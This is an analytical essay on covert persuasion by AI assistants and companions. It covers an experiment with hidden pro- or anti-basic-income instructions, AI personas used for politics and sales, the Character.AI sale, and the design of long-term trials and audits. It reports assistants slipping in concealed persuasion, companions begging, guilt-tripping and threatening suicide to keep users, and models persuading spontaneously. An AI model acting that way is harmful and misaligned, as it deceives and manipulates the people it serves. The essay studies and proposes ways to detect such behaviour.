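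Concealment therefore reduced the seller's gain from active promotion by about 60 per cent, but much of the remaining influence went unnoticed. On average, fewer than one in ten of the books that people identified as promoted really were, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. However, persuading someone to drop an opinion is harder than influencing their choice of book, because someone looking for a book wants a recommendation and may have no view to defend.

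### The cost to the operator

The covert remarks changed what users thought of the assistant more than what they thought of basic income. Compared with the control group, the stealth group was 0.128 SD more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them and 0.120 SD more likely to call it biased. Their willingness to keep using it and their willingness to recommend it to a friend were each 0.113 SD lower. All four differences only just remained significant after Velez and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

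People who had the overt chat were 1.55 SD more likely than those who talked about autumn to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. That increase was about 12 times as large as the stealth group's, while the persuasive effect was about ten times as large. The questions were not identical, since the overt group rated a single conversation and the stealth group rated a service they had used for months. Still, the covert approach seems to have aroused nearly as much suspicion relative to how much it persuaded people.

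Suspicion can also make later arguments less effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people pushed back more during the conversation.

Despite its doubts, the stealth group's trust in the assistant did not fall measurably during the experiment, and its members sent about as many messages as everyone else. But the researchers were paying them to keep chatting, while users who dislike an ordinary app lose nothing by deleting it.

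### Features that could raise or lower the effect

The experiment was in some ways an easy test for covert persuasion. People's minds should be easy to change on the subject it used, the payments guaranteed regular use, and the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. With a divisive subject such as abortion, an assistant would have fewer chances to bring it up, and people would hold firmer opinions.

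A determined operator could also do more than the researchers, who changed only the written instructions and kept the remarks rare and short. A company could train a model to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and had read in the consent form that they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that even a general warning offers some protection.

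How long the effects last is unknown. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment ended, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, the much larger overt effect was not measured later either.

### From an assistant to a character

The assistant had to wait for users to bring up jobs or money. An AI companion can raise a subject itself, for example by sharing news from its character's invented life. Suppose the operator of the AI companion Lena wanted her users to support a basic income. Lena could tell Daniel that trade at the market is bad, and later that her cousin has gone back to college because a trial scheme pays him every month. A few weeks later, she could say that the scheme has closed. Daniel would hear about basic income without mentioning money himself, and might well ask what happened to the cousin.

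A character that sets the agenda can influence what people do, but it may irritate them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for about a month with a companion called Day. Before each session, a second model read the whole chat history and set private goals for the conversation, such as exploring why the user felt guilty about accepting favours. Twelve participants acted on Day's suggestions, including one who went to a bookstore with his girlfriend.

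However, half the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have an agenda of its own. One complained that it kept bringing up law school after she tried to change the subject. When its persistence felt mechanical, people switched topics or ended the session. Day was meant only to learn about its users, and they would probably have been less patient with a companion that kept bringing up politics.

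Choosing the right moment is also difficult for current models. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the messages ten people exchanged with an AI companion over as long as 120 days. The systems tested were barely better than chance at telling when a user's message called for something from the past. When the researchers labelled earlier messages as "memories", models brought up the past more often, even when they didn't need to. A companion working from notes about the message it is meant to promote could easily bring that message up when nothing calls for it.

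Once Lena has raised a subject, she can probably stay on it longer than the assistant could. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that their companions ended each turn with another question, which would give a companion room to make a full argument. But the conversations that users donated for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) included emotional support, shared storytelling and romantic role-play, which offer few natural openings for economic policy. Someone talking about a break-up would find a remark on basic income strange. Beliefs about medicine, family or whether AI has feelings would fit more easily.

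A plot or a warmer manner would probably not make the argument much stronger. Costello and colleagues found that larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling. In the flood-defence experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but warmth did not persuade people by increasing their trust. Lena's story about her cousin might therefore do more to get Daniel to discuss basic income than to change his mind about it.

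The experiment also gives no clear support to the idea that characters persuade through familiarity. Participants had used the assistant for a month before it began to argue, and their average trust in it was then slightly above the middle of the scale. The covert effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 SD) than among those who did not (0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance. This shows that a familiar assistant can have little influence, but few people become attached to a tool for planning trips, and a character they regard as a friend might have more influence.

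A companion's operator also has more to lose, because its users come for the relationship. Appeals to guilt when users say goodbye can keep them chatting, but De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that such tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to give up the app. A companion that pushed a political view might likewise keep users arguing for longer but drive them away from the app.

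The reach calculation gives a sense of how much these differences could matter. The first row of this table uses measured values. The other rows are illustrations, not forecasts, and assume that a character's arguments would work as well as those in the experiment.

| Case | Users reached | Effect on each (SD) | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant making passing remarks | 51 per cent | 0.068 | 0.035 |
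| Character making passing remarks to everyone | 100 per cent | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Character drawing half its users into a full argument | 50 per cent | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The same, if a third of those users quit first | 33 per cent | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Full argument with half the users, a month later | 50 per cent | 0.14 | 0.07 |

A character that raised its subject with every user, but only in passing, would still have a small effect. It would have a far larger effect if it drew half of them into a real argument, even if many others left. However, the 0.36 SD figure comes from people whom researchers had paid to have the conversation, whereas Daniel can tell Lena he would rather talk about something else.

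## What is observed of AI characters already in use

Users of existing AI characters keep talking to them without being paid, unlike the participants in the study by Velez and colleagues. Their behavior therefore shows better than a trial how much time a persuasive character would have with people and which subjects would come up. It is much weaker evidence about whether beliefs change, because people who choose to use a character may already differ from people who don't.

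### Users and hours

Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 participants in their four-week trial before it began, and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. The sample was representative of UK adults on census measures, but everyone in it had agreed to chat with an AI every weekday for a month, so the figures for all UK adults may be lower.

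Few of these people had used anything like Lena. Most (68 per cent) had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. Those percentages appear to refer to the people who had sought company or support. If so, fewer than 2 per cent of UK adults had used a companion app. The odds of having sought company from AI fell by about 2 per cent with each year of age, so a 25-year-old's odds were about one and a half times a 45-year-old's.

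Estimates for teenagers are far higher. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 72 per cent of American teenagers interacted with an AI companion between April and May 2025. Differing definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a survey can count anything from a daily confidant to a character someone tried once.

The best figures on time spent with AI characters come from Character.AI. Lee and Joseph report that it had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, and that they spent over an hour a day there on average. At that rate, a user would take about two weeks to match the 16 hours of drama that Paluck's Rwandan listeners heard in a year.

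But users divide those hours among different characters, of which the site has about 18 million. A few very heavy users may also raise the average. The figure is also two years old. More than half of the site's users were then 24 or younger, and in November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

Users' attention is spread very unevenly across characters. Kieserman and colleagues collected data on 5.76 million characters, and the typical one had exchanged 733 messages with all its users combined. The typical character among the most popular had exchanged 28.8 million. Ordinary users write these characters, so someone with no budget could in principle reach an audience as large as a broadcaster's. The site appeared to check new characters only with a basic keyword filter for terms such as slurs, which would not catch a persona written to promote a political view.

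### What people do with the characters

Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by users and the descriptions of 2,468 characters, some of them the most popular on the site and others chosen at random. They found less interest in companionship than press coverage suggests. Many people wanted intimate role-play, often with a young male character who has power over them, such as a mafia boss or an employer. Others wanted to explore a fantasy world and improvise a story.

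Lee and Joseph found similar themes in the opening messages they studied, including toxic relationships and arranged marriages. The messages tended to make the user weaker and more feminine than the other characters, which the researchers think could subtly reinforce gender roles. This argument resembles Gerbner's, because the influence would come from an assumption shared by millions of characters rather than a message from any one of them. Whether users adopt this assumption cannot be determined from the opening messages. People may enjoy such scenes because they are nothing like the relationships they want.

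Both studies examined what creators wrote, not the conversations that followed, so they do not measure how often characters bring up politics or products. Character.AI presents itself as entertainment, and political debate is probably rare there, but a story can carry a message without a debate. For example, the Tanzanian drama that reduced support for forced marriage had a plot similar to the arranged-marriage scenarios on the site.

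Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT in *AI Fiction in the Wild*. Over a third involved some kind of fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users accounted for much of the fiction, so the share of people who use ChatGPT this way is probably well below a third. The users also may not be typical, because they had agreed to share their conversations through a separate website, Hugging Face.

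Some users kept returning to the same characters. In more than 30 conversations, one user asked for versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user changed details such as which school Meredith attended and whether her scarf was magical. Gupta and colleagues call such users "infinite story demanders" and found that some kept making these requests for months.

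Meredith has a stable name and past, but the user supplies them. An operator who wanted to influence this user could do so only through what the model was free to invent, such as how the other characters react when Meredith interferes. That leaves less room for a message than a scripted serial does. But nobody else reads the story, so no one else could notice a slant in it.

AI fiction also removes the wait between episodes. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan-fiction writer who published a chapter every two weeks and found that a devoted reader was using ChatGPT to generate the next one early. Some researchers expect stories to have lasting effects because people keep thinking about the characters afterwards. A reader who can get the next chapter immediately may do less of that thinking.

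### Companions that discourage users from leaving

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions had asked for reassurance, begged for love, baited users into arguments and made the relationship more intense without being asked. Some sent unwanted sexual messages. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide.

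The chat histories make these accounts more reliable than accounts based on memory alone. But the researchers recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. People with dramatic experiences may be more likely to post, so the study shows that companions can behave this way but not how often they do.

The paper links this behaviour to profit, since companies earn more when users invest in the relationship. That incentive is real, but interviews with users cannot show whether anyone at a company planned a particular message. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction could write like a desperate lover without being instructed to. Either way, the user stays longer, which would give a character with something to promote more chances to mention it.

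### Public personas made entirely with AI

Public characters are easier to observe than private ones, and some already combine politics with sales. The first three rows of the table describe personas with AI-generated faces and bodies. In the last row, human actors read scripts written with the help of AI.

| Persona | Reach | Operator | Disclosure | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Foster, soldier | Over 1 million Instagram followers in four months | Unknown | No AI label on Instagram; a label on her paid page | Subscriptions |
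| Emily Hart, nurse | Over 10,000 followers within weeks; millions of video views | A medical student in India | Presented as real until he spoke to WIRED | A few thousand dollars a month |
| Aitana López, model | 391,000 Instagram followers | The Clueless, an agency | "Virtual soul" in her profile | Over $11,600 a month in 2023 |
| "William", "Omar" and other presenters | Over 45 million YouTube views | Virelox, a media company | Invented identities; no mention of AI scripts | Advertising |

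The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI* (2026) describes Foster's career. (MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the slogan of Donald Trump's movement.) Her pictures, which showed her with fighter jets, Trump and other world leaders, drew more than 100,000 comments. Some commenters pointed out that she was AI, while many others praised her looks or cheered her on.

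One follower of an AI-generated character on Instagram asked why she never replied. Her page on Fanvue, a subscription site, promised an answer to every message but said replies took time because she was "not a robot". The free account therefore worked like a television character, while the paid page offered the private contact of a companion. DT Next's *MAGA fans swooned over this blonde 'dream girl'* reports that the Instagram account has since come down.

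Politics seems to have been a way to attract customers. Sam Gregory, who researches deepfakes at the organisation Witness, told the newspaper that creators probably use current events to spread their posts and then steer viewers to a paid site. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation, sees a greater danger that anonymous operators with large followings could later switch to spreading propaganda. This would resemble a companion's operator introducing a message in the sixth month, but with a public audience.

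The student who ran Emily Hart had a similar motive. According to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), he designed her to appeal to older Trump supporters. KQED, which interviewed him, describes Hart as a Trump supporter with a pickup truck who posted captions about "deporting illegals". IBTimes UK's *Indian Student Behind Top MAGA Influencer Emily Hart Admits She's AI* lists rifles, cold beer and Bible verses among her likes. He gave her opinions her audience already held, which suited a business that depended on their approval.

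Aitana López sells products, including her own skin care line, but does not promote political views. Kandangwa (2026), in *These 5 'influencers' are taking over social media*, reports that the agency The Clueless created her when it was struggling to find reliable human influencers. Its founder, Rubén Cruz, said that a famous actor had asked her out without realising she was AI-generated. The story gives the agency publicity, but if it is true, even a persona that an agency openly presents as its own creation can fool people.

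### Human presenters with AI-written scripts

For *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) and two researchers from Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, investigated the presenters in the table's last row. The presenters posed as independent commentators and mostly attacked Democratic politicians, often under false or exaggerated headlines. Caleb Chan, the founder of Virelox, calls such presenters "ghost creators". One advertisement offered hosts $26 a video. The actor who played William said he had got the job through a broker and did not know who was paying him.

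The channels looked unrelated, but their scripts overlapped. Seven of them used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". The Next Web reports that Riddance analysed 622 transcripts and found the same few themes throughout, mainly high taxes, budget problems and businesses leaving states run by Democrats. A viewer who followed several channels would have heard what seemed to be several people independently reaching the same conclusion. In Quialana, knowing that the neighbours had heard the same broadcast seemed to matter a good deal, but the agreement among these channels was manufactured.

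A person supplies each presenter's face and voice, so these presenters are not AI characters in the full sense. Chan also told Tani that more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts worked on the videos. The videos' 45 million views therefore should not count towards the reach of AI-generated personas. Riddance believes the network used actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels. Semafor had earlier reported on channels with AI-generated presenters. California governor Gavin Newsom's office said it had helped YouTube identify more than 700 accounts, many filled with AI-generated content, which the platform then removed.

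Still, the network shows that scripts written with AI can sustain a character for months, and that whoever is behind the character need not care much about its opinions. A bearded host called Felmon first attacked Trump. His channel went quiet in May as fewer of its videos did well, and within weeks the same man was attacking Democrats on a pro-Trump channel. Chan denies any connection with the second channel. Whoever made the change gave Felmon a new audience instead of trying to change the old one's views, perhaps because his followers would have left.

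After Tani's article appeared, YouTube removed 20 channels for breaking its spam rules, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). Chan then presented himself as a man with political convictions whose studio exposed "hypocritical socialists". Tani had concluded that Chan mainly wanted advertising revenue.

### Large audiences and unchanged minds

None of these reports measured what followers believed before they encountered the persona, so none can show that the persona changed their minds. The ghost creators' videos received about 90,000 comments, roughly one for every 500 views, and commenters are unlikely to be typical viewers. Riddance thought most of the commenters were real but could not rule out a sophisticated fake network.

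Even genuine agreement in the comments would be weak evidence of persuasion, because the operators chose their audiences. According to Virelox's internal figures, 80 per cent of one channel's viewers were over 55 and 80 per cent were male, and the channel gave them more of whatever drew the most views. If most viewers already disliked the politicians the videos attacked, the comments would look much the same whether or not the videos had persuaded anyone. DiResta (2026) says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that the same uncertainty surrounds foreign influence campaigns, which can now use AI to produce more and better material, but without clear evidence that it shifts public opinion.

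A persona might have more effect on what its supporters do. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. Foster's followers clicked through to another site at her suggestion. It is unknown whether they would also donate to a campaign or turn out to vote for her sake, and subscriptions to a page of suggestive photographs are weak evidence on that question.

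### A change of owner at Character.AI

Followers of a public persona can see what it posts, but users of a private companion depend on the company that runs it, and that company can change. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company was still losing large sums even after changes that had made the product worse. Character.AI had millions of devoted users and still lost money, and an owner in that position could be tempted to sell influence over those users.

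Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the brand, the apps and the AI models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney is paying a further $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an investment fund, Octave Fund I, set up the winning company in November 2026. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

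Users' information will move with the platform so that they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and data will not move. The company denied reports that it was selling data to a data buyer, and said that Smirks and Pangs would maintain its safety and privacy standards.

The contract to sell Character.AI, signed in November before the auction, required a court order allowing chats to move without users' further consent, Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what would happen afterwards. An earlier draft had left out all nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*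 (2026). The court could still add protections.

The characters should seem the same to users after the sale. They will keep their names, manner and chat histories, but a different company will be able to edit them. That company will also hold the record of what people told the characters about their health or their marriage under the old owner.

Nothing in the company's statement suggests that the buyer wants to promote a cause, but the price indicates what a buyer who did might have to pay. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports 21 million accounts, so the winning bid comes to about $1.50 for each, though many may be dormant. The buyer of a companion service gets characters that its users already know, so it doesn't have to build an audience for them, as the makers of entertainment-education serials did.

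## How to measure belief change over months

No study described so far has followed people for months as they used a companion meant to change a particular belief. Velez and colleagues came closest in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, but they delivered their hidden message through a general assistant. A trial of a companion could borrow much of their design.

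Suppose researchers want to know whether six months with the AI companion Lena can convince people that tap water is as safe as bottled. They run the trial in cities where this is true, so participants who are persuaded won't be misinformed. The timetable might look like this.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A separate survey team asks people about many subjects, including water |
| 1–4 | Everyone talks to the same Lena, who never brings up water |
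| 5 | Researchers randomly assign people to a Lena who speaks up for tap water or to a placebo Lena |
| 5–28 | Software logs each mention of water, and the survey team sends a short survey every month |
| 27 | Main survey, and a choice between two free gifts |
| 28 | Access to Lena ends |
| 54 | Last survey, then a full explanation |

### Building the trial

Random assignment should wait until people know Lena. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled in Velez and colleagues' study, only 3,196 were active enough in the first weeks to qualify for the main experiment. If the researchers had assigned everyone on the first day, more than a thousand people with little interest in the assistant would have diluted any effect. The researchers also used the opening month to measure how much each person used and trusted the assistant. They then sorted people with similar habits and opinions into blocks of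 20 and assigned groups at random within each block. The results apply only to people who stay for a month, but an operator with a message for the sixth month could not reach people who left before then.

The trial could also test whether people are more easily persuaded by a character they have known longer, which none of the trials of serial drama could do. Researchers would again assign people at random, this time to start receiving the message in week 5 or week 17, and give both groups 12 weeks of it. If the late starters' beliefs changed more than the early starters', with each group compared with the placebo group at the same date, the extra months with Lena would be the likely reason.

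The placebo Lena should have the same name, memory and warmth as the other Lena, and should bring up a neutral subject, such as houseplants, as often as the other brings up water. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people warmed to their chatbot whichever version they had, so a comparison with people who had no chatbot couldn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of company. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect policy views, the comparison group chatted about travel, because half of the study's topics concerned chatbots and simply talking to one might have changed people's views on those topics. A third group with no companion would show the effect of company by itself. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included such a group in a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults.

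Software should log what Lena said about water, how much she said and whether the user replied. Counting mentions alone is not enough. In the covert experiment, 60 per cent of the stealth group saw a mention of basic income, but by the time the final survey opened, only 44 per cent had had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

In both groups, software should also log every message that gave Lena an opening to mention water, whether or not her version would take it. The idea comes from door-to-door campaigning. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) describes an experiment in which canvassers visited the comparison group to talk about recycling. This showed who in that group would have opened the door, so the researchers could compare the people who answered in each group. Velez and colleagues identified openings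 afterwards and found about 18 conversations with an opening per person, with or without the hidden instruction. The comparison is safest when it uses conversations from before the random assignment, because users may raise the subject more often if Lena talks about water.

A separate organisation should run the surveys and ask about many subjects. People who have deleted the app can then still answer, and people who like Lena have less reason to connect the questions with her. In the covert experiment, the weekly surveys asked about both the assistant and basic income, so some participants may have connected the two.

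Beliefs and norms need separate questions. A year of *Musekeweya* changed norms in Rwanda but not beliefs, and averaging the two would have obscured that difference. Here, researchers would ask people whether tap water is safe, and separately how many of their neighbours drink it and what those neighbours would think of someone who served it to guests. Rahmani and colleagues also treat priorities as a separate outcome, because a drama can make an issue seem more important without changing anyone's opinion about it.

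People risk nothing by answering a survey, so the trial also needs a choice with something at stake. In week 27, participants could choose between a reusable water bottle and a bottled-water voucher of equal value. Kirk and colleagues added their unpaid goodbye chat for the same reason. The trial should still ask the belief questions, because people in the petition experiments often acted without changing their attitudes.

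The main survey comes before the final week because participants may become sad about losing Lena. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about losing the chatbot rose sharply in the last week. The last survey, six months later, measures how much of any belief change remains without her. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up of about two weeks cannot show whether a change lasts for months.

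### What could distort the result

Lena's most frequent users may be people who already share her opinions, so the main result should be the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers should also pay people for answering surveys, not for chatting, so that anyone who tires of Lena can stop talking to her without losing pay.

Participants also have not chosen Lena. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a four-week trial in which participants said beforehand whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, a human, both or neither. The AI's support was better only when people had chosen it. Asking Lena's participants the same question would show whether she has more influence on people who want a companion than on people who merely agreed to have one.

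Long studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 37 per cent responded to the follow-up about a year later. Fewer than a third of the people who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' study finished all four weekly conversations. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 per cent of their participants for a month. They paid an hourly wage with weekly bonuses and let people miss one session a week.

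Losing sceptics from one group can create an apparent effect even if nobody changes their mind. Random losses only make the result less precise. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and half of them rate the safety of tap water at 30 out of 100 and half at 70. Both groups average 50, with an SD of 20. Lena's remarks then annoy 100 sceptics so much that they quit and ignore the surveys. The average among the remaining 900 is 52.2, an apparent effect of 0.11 SD, which is three times that of the covert remarks about basic income.

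Baseline answers let researchers check whether the people who stayed in each group held similar views at the start. In the covert experiment, 81 per cent of every group answered the final survey, and the researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out. *Living with AI Companions* corrected for dropout statistically by estimating how likely each person was to return and adjusting the results accordingly, which works only if the researchers have measured what made people leave.

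Some participants may also guess that the study is about Lena's fondness for tap water and say they agree with her because they think the researchers want to hear it. The placebo doesn't solve this problem, because people who talk about houseplants will make a different guess. Separate surveys and the choice of gift should help. A final question about what participants thought the study was for should also help, since an effect found only among those who guessed correctly would be suspect.

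Friends can pass the message from one group to the other. If people with the placebo Lena pick up a quarter of the effect from friends in the other group, the measured gap shrinks by a quarter. Recruiting strangers from many cities prevents most of this spillover, but it removes the discussion among friends that Rogers and colleagues considered so important in Tanzania. To keep that discussion, researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends to the same Lena. For an AI influencer with public posts, they might have to assign whole towns, which takes far more people.

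The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. Researchers should name one main outcome before they see any data and apply a stricter standard to the rest. For questions about the assistant, Velez and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. They also listed six departures from their registered plan, including a check on how many openings people had. They ran this check about 11 hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. Without a public plan, readers could not judge whether such changes matter.

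### How many people it takes

Small effects require large trials. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 7.84 × (1 − R²) / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and R² is the proportion of the variation in final answers that baseline measures predict. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level, and the extra 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

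*A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) explains the term 1 − R². Someone who distrusted tap water in January will probably distrust it in July, whatever Lena says. Adjusting for the January answer removes that predictable variation, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − R². Subtracting the January answer from the July one is less efficient, and if the correlation between the two is below 0.5, it requires a larger sample than using the July answer alone.

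For an effect of 0.034 SD, the size of the covert effect on basic income, the formula gives about 13,600 people per group without baseline measures and about 2,700 with baseline measures that explain 80 per cent of the variation. The table shows other cases.

| Effect (SD) | Example | No baseline | Baseline explains 25 per cent | Baseline explains 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | Covert remarks, everyone assigned | 13,600 | 10,200 | 2,700 |
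| 0.068 | Covert remarks, people they reached | 3,400 | 2,500 | 680 |
| 0.10 | A modest effect | 1,570 | 1,180 | 310 |
| 0.36 | One open argument | 121 | 91 | 24 |

The two baseline columns are close to what Broockman and colleagues found in their canvassing experiment. A single baseline question explained 25 per cent of the variation in later answers, and a combination of several questions explained 81 per cent. Asking a few more questions at baseline can therefore reduce the required sample by thousands of participants. However, 80 per cent is probably optimistic for surveys six months apart.

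Reach matters even more. If Lena talks about water with only half her users, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people. To allow for dropout and end up with 2,700 answers per group, researchers would have to start with about 3,350 people in each group if 81 per cent responded, or about 7,300 if only 37 per cent did.

The same arithmetic gives the effect size a finished trial could have detected. The estimate of the covert effect had a standard error of 0.018 SD. Multiplying this by 2.8, the square root of 7.84, gives a detectable effect of about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the 0.034 SD the researchers found. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a trial that precise would miss it about half the time on a two-sided test, or about 40 per cent of the time on the one-sided test they registered.

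### Measuring without a trial

A platform can run a similar comparison on its own users. When it changes a character, it can keep a small, randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on the old version. On a service with 20 million users, a 1 per cent holdout would contain 200,000 people. Even if only a tenth of them answered a survey, the platform could detect an effect of 0.034 SD without baseline measures.

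A holdout can detect whether a change to the character altered what users do and, when combined with a survey, what they believe. It cannot show how having a companion affects people, since both groups have one. It also requires the company's cooperation, and a company that had secretly made its characters promote a message would have little desire to publish the result.

Researchers can collect donated data without the company's help. Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which they can share with researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated their chat histories, which recorded the time of each message and the model that answered. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four chatbots.

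Donated chat histories can show how often a real companion raises a subject over months and how its user responds. Combined with repeated surveys, they could also show whether beliefs shifted after those conversations, but not whether the conversations caused the shift. Donors are also not typical users. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them.

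The files are also incomplete. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated companion chats and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short exchanges. These chats did not include the settings behind each character, so a reader could see that Lena praised tap water but not whether anyone had told her to.

A replay audit looks for that instruction's effect by sending the same user messages to a model under different instructions and comparing the replies. Velez and colleagues used this method to develop their covert instruction. Under their first draft, the model mentioned basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when told to favour it and in 2 of 40 when told to oppose it. After revision, the rates on 100 new messages were 30 and 23 per cent. But the gap widened again in the first week of real use, when 29 per cent of people assigned the favourable version encountered the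 subject, compared with 16 per cent of those assigned the opposing version. Short replays evidently miss some of what happens in longer conversations.

Outsiders who cannot see a companion's instructions can still send it the same messages every week and look for changes. If a character brings up its subject in 3.4 per cent of conversations, as the covert assistant did, an auditor who starts 20 conversations has a 50 per cent chance of missing it. With 100 conversations, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Auditors using a new account might still miss a message that appears only after six months, or only for users with certain saved notes, so they would need accounts with long invented histories.

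Audits measure what a character says, not what users come to believe. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) used simulated conversations to find persuasive techniques that models use without being told to, but simulated conversations can't show whether real people's beliefs change. An audit could show that Lena praises tap water every week, but not whether Daniel believes her.

### Consent, distress and saying goodbye

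People cannot give fully informed consent to a covert message without learning that it exists. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information but did not tell them the subject, and two university review boards classed the study as exempt. The same approach would suit the tap-water trial. A trial that tried to make parents afraid of vaccines would be indefensible, no matter how good the consent form was. Researchers can therefore test persuasion towards the truth or on matters of opinion, but they can only infer how well a companion would spread a dangerous falsehood.

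If researchers debrief participants in week 28 by explaining that Lena had an agenda, the last survey can no longer measure how long her influence would have lasted on its own. The timetable therefore postpones the debriefing by six months, which is easier to justify when the message is true and participants have agreed in advance to a delay. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who had quit early, and let them have their data permanently deleted. Deletion is especially important in a trial with a companion, because people may have confided things they would not have told a researcher.

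Some participants will be lonely or unwell, and these may be the people most attached to Lena. Excluding them would protect them but leave their reactions unknown. A pilot can find some problems before the main study. When Akbulut and colleagues tested their chatbot on 119 people for two days, it sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, but people used it only for technical faults. When Velez and colleagues had an assistant promote social media, they instructed it to drop its argument at any sign of distress, and Lena should have the same rule.

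Ending the trial can cause harm. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users who lose a companion report grief comparable to that of losing a person, while those who end the relationship themselves find more closure. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites a study in which some Replika users experienced the 2023 removal of erotic role-play as their companion's death. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies have no established rules for ending such services.

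Researchers should therefore give the end date at sign-up and offer a last conversation. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 16 per cent of people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the other versions. A gentler plan would end the persuasive message but let people keep talking to Lena. The last survey would measure how much belief change remains while people still have her, which may be more than would remain without her.

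### What a regulator could require

Some useful measures would reveal nothing about users, while others would require access to very private conversations.

| Requirement for the provider | What it could reveal | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a dated record of every change to characters' instructions and training | Whether someone gave a character a message, and when | Almost none, unless instructions contain notes about users |
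| Let auditors create test accounts with invented histories | What characters say to different kinds of user | None for real users |
| Publish counts of how often characters raise listed subjects | How many people a message reaches | Software must scan private chats, but only totals leave the company |
| Give users a full export, including saved notes and character settings | How a character treated one person over months | The user decides, but chats contain other people's secrets |
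| Keep holdout groups and let an outside body survey them | Whether a change to a character altered beliefs | Someone must link people's opinions to their accounts |
| Hand over complete chat logs | Nearly everything a character said | Severe |

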